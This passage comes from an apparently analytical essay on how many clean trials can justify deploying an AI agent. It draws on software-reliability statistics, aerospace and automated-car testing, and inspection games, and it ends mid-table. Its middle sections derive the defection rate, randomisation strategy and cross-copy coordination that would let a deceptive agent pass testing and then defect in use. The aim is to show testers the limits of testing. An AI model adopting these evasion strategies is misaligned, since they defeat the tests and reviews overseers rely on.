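Software reliability researchers have developed a more cautious method, *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the probabilities for which there is strong evidence, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the worst answer among those that fit these statements. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply it to software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successes in a row justify 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst within each range. The same claim then requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 successes, depending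 on where the ranges begin and end.

A worst-case prior is the worst only for a particular claim and test record. Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute", so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for everything. Winkler and colleagues would object to using worst-case priors at all. They want analysts to be candid about all they know and to report the full posterior, because a deliberately high estimate can make a later calculation less safe, as it did in the newborn screening case. Their advice is sound when analysts have the relevant knowledge, but they mostly lack it for an AI agent that may be choosing its own defection rate. In that situation, the worst case at least shows how much of a reassuring answer comes from the prior.

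### The probability of perfection

A uniform prior on an agent's failure rate gives zero probability that the agent will never fail, however long its clean record. The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out a version of this problem in 1918. If one starts with every proportion equally likely, a general law stays improbable until one has examined most of the cases it covers. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the remedy to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who gave the law a prior probability of its own. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a formula. With a 50% prior for "no exceptions" and a uniform prior otherwise, the probability that there are no exceptions rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n clean trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, who had earlier supported the uniform prior, also accept in *On the Certainty of an Inductive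 Inference* (2024) that a clean record may call for some prior weight on a rate of exactly zero.

Haldane's formula would be dangerous in the running example. After 10,000 clean trials, it makes the developer 99.99% sure that the agent will never defect, even though an agent that defects once in a million tasks would pass the same test 99.0% of the time. The formula gives this result because it treats all defection rates as equally likely if the agent is unsafe, and nearly all of those rates are high enough for the test to catch. If the developer instead starts with a 50% chance that the agent is safe and a 50% chance that it defects once in a million tasks, 10,000 clean trials raise the probability that it is safe only to 50.2%.

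Researchers at City University London, including Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and Xingyu Zhao, have worked out how to give weight to a rate of zero without this overconfidence. They call that weight the *probability of perfection*, or of fault-freeness. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines a perfect system as one that will never fail in a given operating environment, however long people use it.

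The more a system will be used, the more it helps to be confident that it is perfect rather than just that its failure rate is low. To be 99% sure of no failures in 100 demands, an assessor needs the system's failure rate to be about 1 in 10,000 or lower. The rate must be about 1 in a million or lower for 10,000 demands, and about 1 in a billion or lower for the 10 million tasks in the running example. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least 99% sure of no failures in all three cases.

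Strigini and Povyakalo combine the probability of perfection with a clean record. If θ is the prior probability of perfection and q is the failure rate of an imperfect system, the chance of N further clean trials after n is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+N)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

Since nobody knows q, the chance per test that an agent capable of misbehaving does so, the calculation uses the value that makes a second clean run of the same length least likely. That value is intermediate, because a very high q would probably have shown up in the first run and a very low one would hardly matter in use. If the prior probability that the agent never misbehaves is 50%, the chance of a second clean run is above 80%, and if the prior is 90%, it is above 95%. Laplace's rule gives only 50%.

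The gain from testing almost disappears when deployment is much longer than the test. With a 90% prior in the running example, the worst value of q is about 7 in 10 million, close to the agent's actual rate, and the chance of a deployment without defections is 90.07%. The developer could already count on 90% before the 10,000 trials, so the trials add only 0.07 percentage points.

Testing does little to raise the probability that a program is perfect if very low failure rates are possible. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 90% sure that a program is perfect and assigns 5% probability to failure rates of 1 in 1,000 or more and 5% to rates between zero and that level. In the worst case, no number of clean trials can raise the assessor's belief in perfection above 94.7%, because the 5% assigned to the lower rates may all belong to a rate too small for any test to detect.

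They regard this as too pessimistic for ordinary software, because a reasonable assessor would not normally concentrate belief on one particular non-zero failure rate. With a smooth, single-peaked curve in place of the worst-case prior, 100,000 clean trials raise the belief in perfection to 99.9%. But they allow exceptions where someone has specific knowledge of how a failure could arise. A strategic agent seems to be one, because unlike an ordinary bug, it has a reason to keep its failure rate just below what a test can detect. The smooth curve gives an imperfect system less than a 0.1% chance of failing as rarely as once in a million trials, which is very optimistic for such an agent.

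*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that a single failure reduces the probability of a law without exceptions to zero, while a forecast from a uniform prior barely changes. Under that prior, one failure in 10,000 trials, instead of none, raises the predicted chance of failure on the next trial from 1 in 10,002 to 2 in 10,002. Strigini and Povyakalo consider it a strength that one failure defeats the argument for perfection, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the cause.

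### Where the prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues would base belief that conventional software is perfect on a design simple enough for its makers to get right, perhaps supported by formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Neither helps much with a large language model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from a design an engineer can read, and "does no deliberate harm" is hard to turn into a specification. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

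It is odd to expect literal perfection from a language model. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely words, the model gives every possible next word some probability, so almost any harmful output could appear by accident. A rate of exactly zero makes more sense for defections, which are deliberate, because an agent with no aim that defection would serve has no reason to defect. Evidence for a high prior probability that an agent never defects would therefore have to concern its aims, for example what its training rewarded or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings.

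*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, would give a system's data, hardware and model separate priors before deployment and update them as the system runs. A clean record would then count in the calculation, but developers would still have to justify the numbers they used.

Earlier models from the same training process can also provide evidence. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession to development methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after five good models in a row, the chance that the next will be good is 6/7, or 86%. Even that figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for conventional software. A new AI model is often more capable than its predecessors, and may be better at recognising tests.

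The earlier models may also not have been free of defections. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that nobody can be certain a past product was faultless, and suggest settling for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate so close to zero that it makes little difference over the planned period of use. For 10 million tasks, a rate of one in a billion would be low enough, since it leaves a 1% chance of any defection. But establishing that rate from the record of earlier models would take billions of tasks in which someone would have noticed a defection. If reviewers checked only a small sample of what those models did, a model that defected once in a million tasks could also have left a clean record.

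## How many trials would deployment on a large scale require?

A developer can turn a tolerance for harm into a test size in two steps. The chance of at least one failure in N tasks is never more than the expected number of failures, Np. To keep that chance below a tolerance ε, it is therefore enough that

p ≤ ε/N.

By the rule of three, excluding higher rates with 95% confidence takes about 3/p clean trials, which gives

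n ≈ 3N/ε.

For 10 million tasks and a tolerance ε of 1%, the defection rate must be no more than one in a billion, and the developer needs 3 billion clean trials to show that it is. The test is 300 times as large as the deployment, and that ratio, 3/ε, is the same for a deployment of any size.

| What the developer will tolerate in 10 million tasks | Highest acceptable defection rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
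|---|---|---|
| 10 defections on average | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 defection on average | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A 10% chance of any defection | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| A 1% chance of any defection | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| A 0.1% chance of any defection | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

The formula also works backwards. With a tolerance of 1%, the developer's 10,000 clean trials are enough to justify a deployment of 33 tasks.

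Ten million tasks is not a large deployment by 2026 standards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents alone produced tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) in five months. Codex, the company's coding agent for customers, had 5 million weekly users in early June (Help Net Security, *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*, 2026) and 20 million by late August (Huxiu, *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓*, 2026). If each of those 20 million users gave Codex only one task a week, it would do about a billion tasks a year. A 1% tolerance for the year would require about 300 billion clean trials.

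### NASA's version of the problem

Aerospace engineers faced these numbers decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether testing could show that software was safe enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. Such systems typically needed a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli used one in a billion for a ten-hour mission as their example.

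If failures occur at a constant rate, a system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10 copies at once cuts the average wait for the first failure to about 114,000 years, testing 100 cuts it to about 11,400, and testing 10,000 cuts it to 114. Butler and Finelli thought a project could usually afford at most 10 copies, because fault-tolerant computers were so expensive.

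These are average waits for a single failure, and a convincing test would take longer. Butler and Finelli used one failure because it gives the shortest test, but warned that such a test would carry extremely large risks of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires a test that runs for three times the average wait without a failure. That is about 3.4 million years for one copy, or 340 years for 10,000 copies.

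Finding and fixing bugs would still take too long to reach the target failure rate. *Reliability growth models* use the failure rates measured after successive fixes to predict the rate after the latest one. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage of debugging and on 0.08% at the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate about fourfold. A flight control system handles about 10 inputs a second, so the target allows roughly one failure in 360 trillion inputs. The program would need 23 fixes to meet that target, and finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

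The saving is small because a tester can't fix a bug until it has caused a failure. The last bug to be fixed is nearly as rare as the failures the target allows, so waiting for it to appear takes nearly as long as testing the finished program. If each fix cuts the failure rate fourfold, debugging can shorten the wait by a factor of about four at most. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues down to rates about 100 billion times lower than any the experiment measured.

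Another hope was to combine several less reliable programs. Three teams could each write a version, and the system would follow the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two of them fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as one in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that coincident failures are rare enough, a tester would have to run the combined system for about as long as before.

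### Systems that act rarely

Butler and Finelli did find an exception. Their formula for the average test time is

test time = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time it takes to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in use, t is the length of the mission in hours, and P is the acceptable probability of failure. If a system receives few inputs in use and a tester can run each one quickly, the test becomes much shorter. With a tenth of a second per input and the same one-in-a-billion target, the figures are:

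| Inputs in use | Average number in a ten-hour mission | Average test time until the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 360,000 | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 36,000 | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 600 | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 10 | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 0.42 | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 0.014 | 16 days |

Sixteen days of testing is practical, and so are the 48 failure-free days needed for 95% confidence. But Butler and Finelli regarded the table as optimistic. The tester can't choose how often a system has to act, and a system that acts rarely usually does more work each time, so R tends to rise as K falls. The tester also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

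For an AI agent, K × t is the deployment volume N, and P is the tolerance ε. Multiplying the average wait by three for 95% confidence again gives 3N/ε trials, each taking time R. The exception therefore covers agents with a small, specialised job. If a company plans to use an agent for only 100 sensitive tasks, a 1% tolerance requires 30,000 clean trials. That number is large but not unreasonable, provided the company can produce 30,000 tasks like the real ones.

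### What copying an agent can and cannot do

Software is much easier to copy than a flight computer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a system that cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours by running agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once. If each task takes ten minutes, 3 billion trials would take one agent 57,000 years, but a million copies could finish them in three weeks.

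Copying the agent shortens the testing time but doesn't reduce the amount of work. The developer still has to run 300 tasks in testing for every task in deployment. If a test task costs as much as a real one, testing costs 300 times as much as running the agent for its whole deployment. Cheaper computing doesn't change this ratio, since it lowers both costs by the same proportion.

Kapoor and Stroebl ran agents 21,730 times, on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Harder tasks cost far more. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce the results of published machine learning papers. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one attempt with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400, plus $66 for a smaller model to grade it. At these prices, the tests for a deployment of 10 million tasks would cost:

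| Clean trials | What they show, at 95% confidence | Cost at $1.84 each | Cost at $466 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At most 3,000 defections on average | $18,000 | $4.7 million |
| 3 million | At most 10 defections on average | $5.5 million | $1.4 billion |
| 3 billion | At most a 1% chance of any defection | $5.5 billion | $1.4 trillion |

A large AI company could afford the 3 million trials at the lower price. But people are giving agents longer tasks, which cost more to run. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold increase, during the first half of 2026, in the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

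Even an ordinary evaluation is expensive for a university or a small company, so researchers have found ways to make benchmarks cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 and studies how to select a smaller set of tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200 and describes a method that predicts how a run will end and stops it early.

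Using fewer tasks or stopping runs early doesn't help much in ruling out rare defections. Hugging Face reports that testers can shrink agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still rank the agents in the same order, but dropping half the tasks doubles the upper confidence bound on the defection rate. Stopping a run early could also miss an agent that behaves well for most of a task and defects near the end.

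### Judging the results

The 3/n bound assumes that the tester recognises every failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists perfect failure detection among the conditions for using such figures, and points out that one failure can hide another. If the tester recognises only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many clean trials for the same bound.

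People can't check 3 billion trials, because at one minute each the work would take 25,000 people a full year. Another AI model has to do most of the checking, and a good one may cost more than the agent it is judging. For PaperBench, grading with o1 would cost about $830 a paper, roughly twice the cost of the agent's attempt. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless trial in a million, people would still have 3,000 false alarms to investigate.

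Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reached a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they revisited their 1993 paper on the limits of testing and thought its basic message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt was then whether one could trust the simulation and the *test oracle*, the method for deciding whether each result is correct. A billion trials with no observed failure give little assurance if there is a one-in-ten chance that the oracle can't recognise the failure at all.

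Littlewood and Strigini also replied that their 1993 paper had set no fixed limit on the failure rates a tester can demonstrate, though it was commonly cited as showing that nobody could demonstrate rates below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They said that what a tester can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. This seems right for AI agents, since testers can demonstrate a far lower failure rate on a cheap task with a result that a program can check than on a day of research that an expert has to read.

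### Realistic tasks and short deadlines

The trials also have to resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, says that the company can't put a model in every possible environment and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It also finds that a test environment that seemed real to one model may look artificial to the next, because improved models are better at noticing made-up data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools.

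OpenAI gets some realistic tasks by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model continue from the same point. For agents, a second model simulates the software tools' responses. Recorded traffic can supply far more tasks than people could write by hand, but the simulated responses can still reveal that the situation is not real.

Some realistic tasks are expensive to create. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a testing company, EquiStamp, that was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive said the company would have to buy them, and that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At the lower price, the 299 needed to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would cost about $15 million.

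Outside testers often have little time as well. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. Suppose a tester could run 1,000 agents at once on ten-minute tasks, a generous assumption under those conditions. The tester could complete 720,000 trials in five days. If no agent defected, the upper bound on the defection rate would be about 4 in a million, which still allows 42 defections on average over 10 million deployed tasks. The full 3 billion trials would take the same tester 57 years.

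### Learning from use: the case of automated cars

Makers of automated cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, started from the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so showing that automated cars cause no more of them would take only a few million miles without an injury.

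Companies got most of their miles by putting the cars into service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 50. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a whole but much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because Waymo's total would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death even if no one had died. The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove, which Quartz (2026) notes were all pre-mapped urban roads.

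*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the usual practice as starting a new type of automated vehicle on a small scale and expanding gradually if there are no surprises. Littlewood and Strigini likewise suggest that society might accept a less demanding requirement at the start of a system's life. They see this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by claiming more than the tests can prove.

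A developer can release an AI agent in the same way, but the early stages are risky. Each time the developer doubles the total number of tasks after a clean record, the rule of three allows for as many as three defections on average in the new batch. Gradual release makes sense if someone would notice the first defection and could repair the damage, but not if a single defection would be catastrophic.

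*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how a small release can help. It reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. Running the old tests a thousand times more might not have revealed these failures, because the tests may not have included the situations that caused them.

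## How rarely would an agent misbehave if it were trying to pass?

The calculations so far treat the failure rate as a fixed property of the agent, but an agent that misbehaves on purpose may be able to set its own rate. If it defects often, the developer will probably catch it during testing and never deploy it, but if it defects very rarely, it may never defect during deployment. A rate in between gives the agent its best chance of passing the test and then defecting at least once in use. A tester who doesn't know the agent's rate can plan for this one, because every other rate is less dangerous.

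### The worst-case rate

In the coin-toss model, the chance of a clean record is e^(−np), and the chance of at least one defection in use is 1 − e^(−Np). The chance of both is

e^(−np)(1 − e^(−Np)).

As p rises, the first factor shrinks and the second grows. The product peaks where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which happens when

N·e^(−Np) = n(1 − e^(−Np)), or e^(−Np) = n/(n + N).

Taking logarithms gives the worst-case rate:

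p = ln(1 + N/n)/N.

In the running example N/n is 1,000, so the worst-case rate is 6.9 in 10 million. An agent with that rate passes the test with probability 99.3% and defects at least once in use with probability 99.9%. The chance of both is 99.2%, compared with 99.0% at the example's original rate of one in a million, so an agent that misjudged the best rate somewhat would still be almost as likely to pass and then defect.

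Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that faces 1,000 test tasks and then 10,000 deployed ones. If it defected at a fixed rate of 1%, it would have almost no chance of passing. At the worst-case rate, about once in 4,200 tasks, it would have a 71.5% chance of passing and then planting at least one security hole.

Putting the worst-case rate back into the formula gives the highest chance that any rate can achieve:

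[N/(n + N)] × [n/(n + N)]^(n/N).

This depends only on how large the test is compared with the deployment. For 10 million deployed tasks, the figures are:

| Test size | Worst-case rate | Chance of passing | Chance of defecting in use | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.9 in 10 million | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.6 in 10 million | 95.5% | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| 1 million | 2.4 in 10 million | 78.7% | 90.9% | 71.5% |
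| 10 million | 6.9 in 100 million | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70 million | 1.3 in 100 million | 39.3% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| 370 million | 2.7 in 1 billion | 37.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

If the test has as many trials as the deployment, an agent can have up to a 25% chance of passing the test and then misbehaving at least once in deployment. Keeping that chance to 5% or less takes a test about seven times as large as the deployment. When the test is much longer than the deployment, the highest chance is roughly 0.37N/n, where N is the number of deployment trials and n is the number of test trials, so cutting it by a factor of five takes about five times as many test trials.

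A test seven times as large as the deployment is huge, but with a tolerance of 5%, the rule of three formula, 3N/ε, gives one 60 times as large. The shorter test limits the chance, judged before testing starts, that the developer will release an agent that then defects, but not the chance that an agent will defect once it has passed. In the table, the worst-case agent still has a 12.5% chance of defecting in use if it gets through 70 million trials. The chance judged before testing is lower, at 4.9%, only because the test stops this agent 61% of the time.

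The 4.9% holds only if the developer takes a failed test as final. Suppose the developer instead retrains the agent after each failure and tests it again until it passes, but the retraining doesn't change its defection rate. The agent will eventually pass, so the chance that it is released and then defects is back to 12.5%. With unlimited attempts, an agent with a higher defection rate would be even more dangerous.

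The calculation also assumes that the agent needs only one defection. If its aims require many, it would do better to maximise the average number of defections that get past the test, Np·e^(−np), which peaks at p = 1/n. In the running example, that rate is 1 in 10,000. The agent then passes only 37% of the time, but defects about 1,000 times when it does pass. A test designed to detect rates as low as 7 in 10 million is more than strict enough for such an agent.

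### Would it randomise or wait?

An agent that could count its tasks would have no reason to defect at random. It could behave well for the first n tasks and defect on the next one. When the test is as large as the deployment, this strategy would always succeed, while random defection would succeed at most 25% of the time.

The random strategy makes sense only for an agent that can't tell whether it is being tested. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a test is effective only if the agent can't distinguish a simulated environment from the real world, so it must also forget whether it has acted in a simulated one before. A language model agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones nearly meets the second condition.

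Such an agent has to follow the same rule on all tasks that look the same to it. A fixed rule would make it either defect on the first trial and fail, or never defect. It can behave in the test and defect later only if its rule involves chance. Game theorists call this the problem of the absent-minded driver, who needs to leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. Any fixed plan would make him take the first exit or miss both, so he has to choose at random. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes the puzzle as directly relevant to AI agents that have lost their memory, or that know they are one of several copies with the same information.

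If some clue were more common in use than in testing, the agent would rely less on chance, since it could misbehave only on tasks with that clue. At the extreme, an agent that recognises every test can wait until it is in use to misbehave, so adding trials is useless.

An agent also has to be able to keep its misbehavior to a very low rate. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) concludes that frontier models are surprisingly good at acting at very low chosen rates, which weakens safety arguments that assume they can't.

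*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* cautions that its results do not imply that AI agents will behave as game theory predicts for rational players. The worst-case calculation does not depend on that prediction, because its ceiling on the agent's chance of success applies to every constant rate of misbehavior, whether the agent worked the rate out, guessed it or acquired it by accident in training. A poor rate only makes the agent less likely to succeed.

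### Do the copies choose independently?

A developer usually runs many copies of an agent at once. Copies with the same information would presumably settle on the same rate of misbehaviour. The formula also requires each copy to make its own random choice, so that one copy's good behaviour doesn't help predict what the next will do.

Suppose instead that all the copies running on a given day act on the same random draw. If the test takes five days and the deployment lasts a year, then n is 5 and N is 365, however many tasks the copies complete each day. Even seventy million trials in those five days would count as only five. The worst-case rate is about 1.2% a day, at which the chance of passing and then defecting is 93%.

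The tester therefore has to count independent draws instead of tasks, and can get more of them by varying whatever the runs have in common, such as the date or the random seed. Linked choices also make the agent easier to catch in review, because if all of a day's copies defect together, reviewers who check even a small sample of that day's work are very likely to see it.

### How much does fear of failure lower the rate?

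In the worst-case calculation, the agent minds failing the test no more than passing it and never defecting. An agent that expected failure to cost it something extra would choose a lower rate. Say that defecting at least once in use is worth G to the agent and that failing the test costs it L. Its average payoff is

G·e^(−np)(1 − e^(−Np)) − L(1 − e^(−np)),

which is highest at

p = (1/N)·ln[(1 + N/n)/(1 + L/G)].

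If L/G is N/n or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the agent's best choice is never to defect. In the running example, that point comes when failure costs the agent 1,000 times what it could gain:

| Cost of failing, as a multiple of the gain | Agent's best rate | Chance of passing and defecting in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 in 10 million | 99.2% |
| 1 | 6.2 in 10 million | 99.2% |
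| 10 | 4.5 in 10 million | 98.5% |
| 100 | 2.3 in 10 million | 89.7% |
| 500 | 0.7 in 10 million | 49.9% |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 0% |

The risk of failing does little to deter the agent here because the test is such a small share of its tasks. If the agent planned to defect once, at a random point among all its test and deployment tasks, the chance of its defecting during the test would be n/(n + N), or about 1 in 1,001. A test a tenth as large as the deployment would deter the agent if its loss from failing were ten times its gain from defecting.

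It is hard to know what an AI agent has to lose. An agent with long-term aims might lose everything if developers retrained it, while one that expected a newer model to replace it next month might lose very little. The chance that reviewers will catch an agent during deployment should make it misbehave even less often, provided they can recognise misbehaviour.

### When does breaking the rules not pay?

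Arms control analysts have worked on this question since the early 1960s. They call the situation an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping an agreement it may want to break. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

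The basic condition for deterrence takes one line to derive. If the inspector catches a violation with probability P, the violator's average payoff is

(1 − P) × gain − P × penalty.

Complying brings a payoff of zero. Violation therefore doesn't pay when

P > gain/(gain + penalty).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives an equivalent condition in terms of the chance that the inspector misses the violation. The inspector has to catch more than half of violations if the penalty equals the gain, but only slightly more than 1% if the penalty is 99 times the gain. The threshold in the previous table comes from the same condition, with n/(n + N) as the chance of catching the agent.

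One of Avenhaus' examples is ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. Travelling without a ticket costs the same on average as buying one when the chance of an inspection is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that means checking one passenger in 20. If each check costs €1.50, the model predicts that 2.5% of passengers will travel without paying, which is just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks.

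The real figures for Munich roughly matched the recommended inspection rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors were recovering only about half their cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before their tickets could be checked. The inspectors also didn't allow enough for differences in when and how often people travelled.

The condition seems to suggest a cheap policy of very few checks and an enormous penalty. Spengler traces this idea to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker and describes an objection by George Tsebelis. Becker's result holds if the chance of detection is fixed from outside. If the inspector also chooses strategically, a larger penalty allows the inspector to check less often, and the violation rate need not fall. In a simple game where the inspector gains nothing from the penalty, the violation rate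 depends only on the inspector's own costs and benefits. (In Munich the inspectors collect the fines, so a larger fine does reduce fare dodging.)

A more serious difficulty is estimating the gain and the penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that in many applications this can be done only very roughly or not at all. They recall a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where administrators wanted to require the same detection probability for all countries, even though countries have different incentives to cheat. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem". Developers know even less about what an AI agent would gain from defecting, so the condition is more useful for comparing review policies than for showing that any one of them deters defection.

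### Dresher's inspection game

An inspector who can check only a few times also has to decide when to check. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the game as a series of periods. In each period, the inspector decides whether to use an inspection while the other side decides whether to commit a violation.

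In the simplest version, the other side wants to violate once, sees every inspection and knows how many are left. An inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period. Catching a violation ends the game and gives the inspector 1 point. An undetected violation costs the inspector 1 point, and full compliance scores 0. The other side's score is always the negative of the inspector's.

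With two periods and one inspection, the inspector's payoffs for the choices in the first period are:

| | Other side complies | Other side violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The −1 at the top left is there because the inspector has used the only inspection, so the other side can safely violate in the second period. The 0 is there because the inspector still has the inspection and will certainly use it in the second period, so the other side complies.

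Each side has to randomize, because the other could exploit a predictable choice. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability x, its average payoff is −x when the other side complies in that period and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 when it violates. These are equal when x = 1/3. If the other side violates in the first period with probability y, the inspector gets 2y − 1 by inspecting and −y by waiting, which are equal when y = 1/3. Each side therefore acts in the first period with probability 1/3, and the value of the game to the inspector is −1/3. The inspector catches a violation one time in nine, misses one four times in nine, and sees full compliance the other four times.

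For T periods and m inspections, von Stengel's general solution reduces in this version to

value = −C(T − 1, m) / [C(T, 0) + C(T, 1) + … + C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of T. With ten periods, the value is −0.82 for one inspection and −0.20 for five. Five inspections in ten periods are better for the inspector than one in two, although the share of periods is the same, because the other side has to wait longer for the inspections to run out.

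The inspector is at a disadvantage largely because the other side can see the inspections. If the other side couldn't see them in the two-period game, the inspector could choose either period with equal probability. A violation would then succeed half the time and gain nothing on average, so the value of the game would rise from −1/3 to 0. A developer has this advantage when reviewing an agent's work afterwards without telling the agent which tasks were reviewed.

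Von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts in which the last provides enough material for a nuclear bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations the other side plans, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. The inspector can therefore follow the schedule without knowing what happened in unchecked periods. If detection ends the game but brings no further penalty, the best schedule is a random sample in which every set of m periods is equally likely.

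The schedule changes if the game continues after a violation is detected. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, considers a firm that can dump truckloads of toxic waste in the river or pay to dispose of them legally. The firm loses 1 unit each time an inspector catches it dumping. If it has 20 loads, 20 days, and a legal disposal cost of half a unit per load, an inspector with only one inspection should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. Ferguson and Melolidakis think von Stengel's version, where the first detection ends the game, suits arms control better. It also seems the better model for an AI agent that a developer would withdraw after one confirmed defection.

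### Why an inspector should announce the odds

In Dresher's game, one side's loss is the other's gain, so the inspector is pleased to catch a violation. Real inspectors would usually prefer that no violation had occurred. Maschler (1966) took this into account in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* and let the inspector announce a random inspection schedule in advance. The other side can't openly threaten to violate the agreement, because it has promised to comply.

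The two-period game shows what the inspector gains. Suppose a violation that the inspector catches still costs the inspector half a point, while one that succeeds costs a full point. The other side's payoffs are the same as before. Without an announcement, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, but the other side now violates in that period with probability 2/3. With a binding announcement of the same 1/3, the other side complies for as long as an inspection remains:

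| | No announcement | Binding announcement |
|---|---|---|
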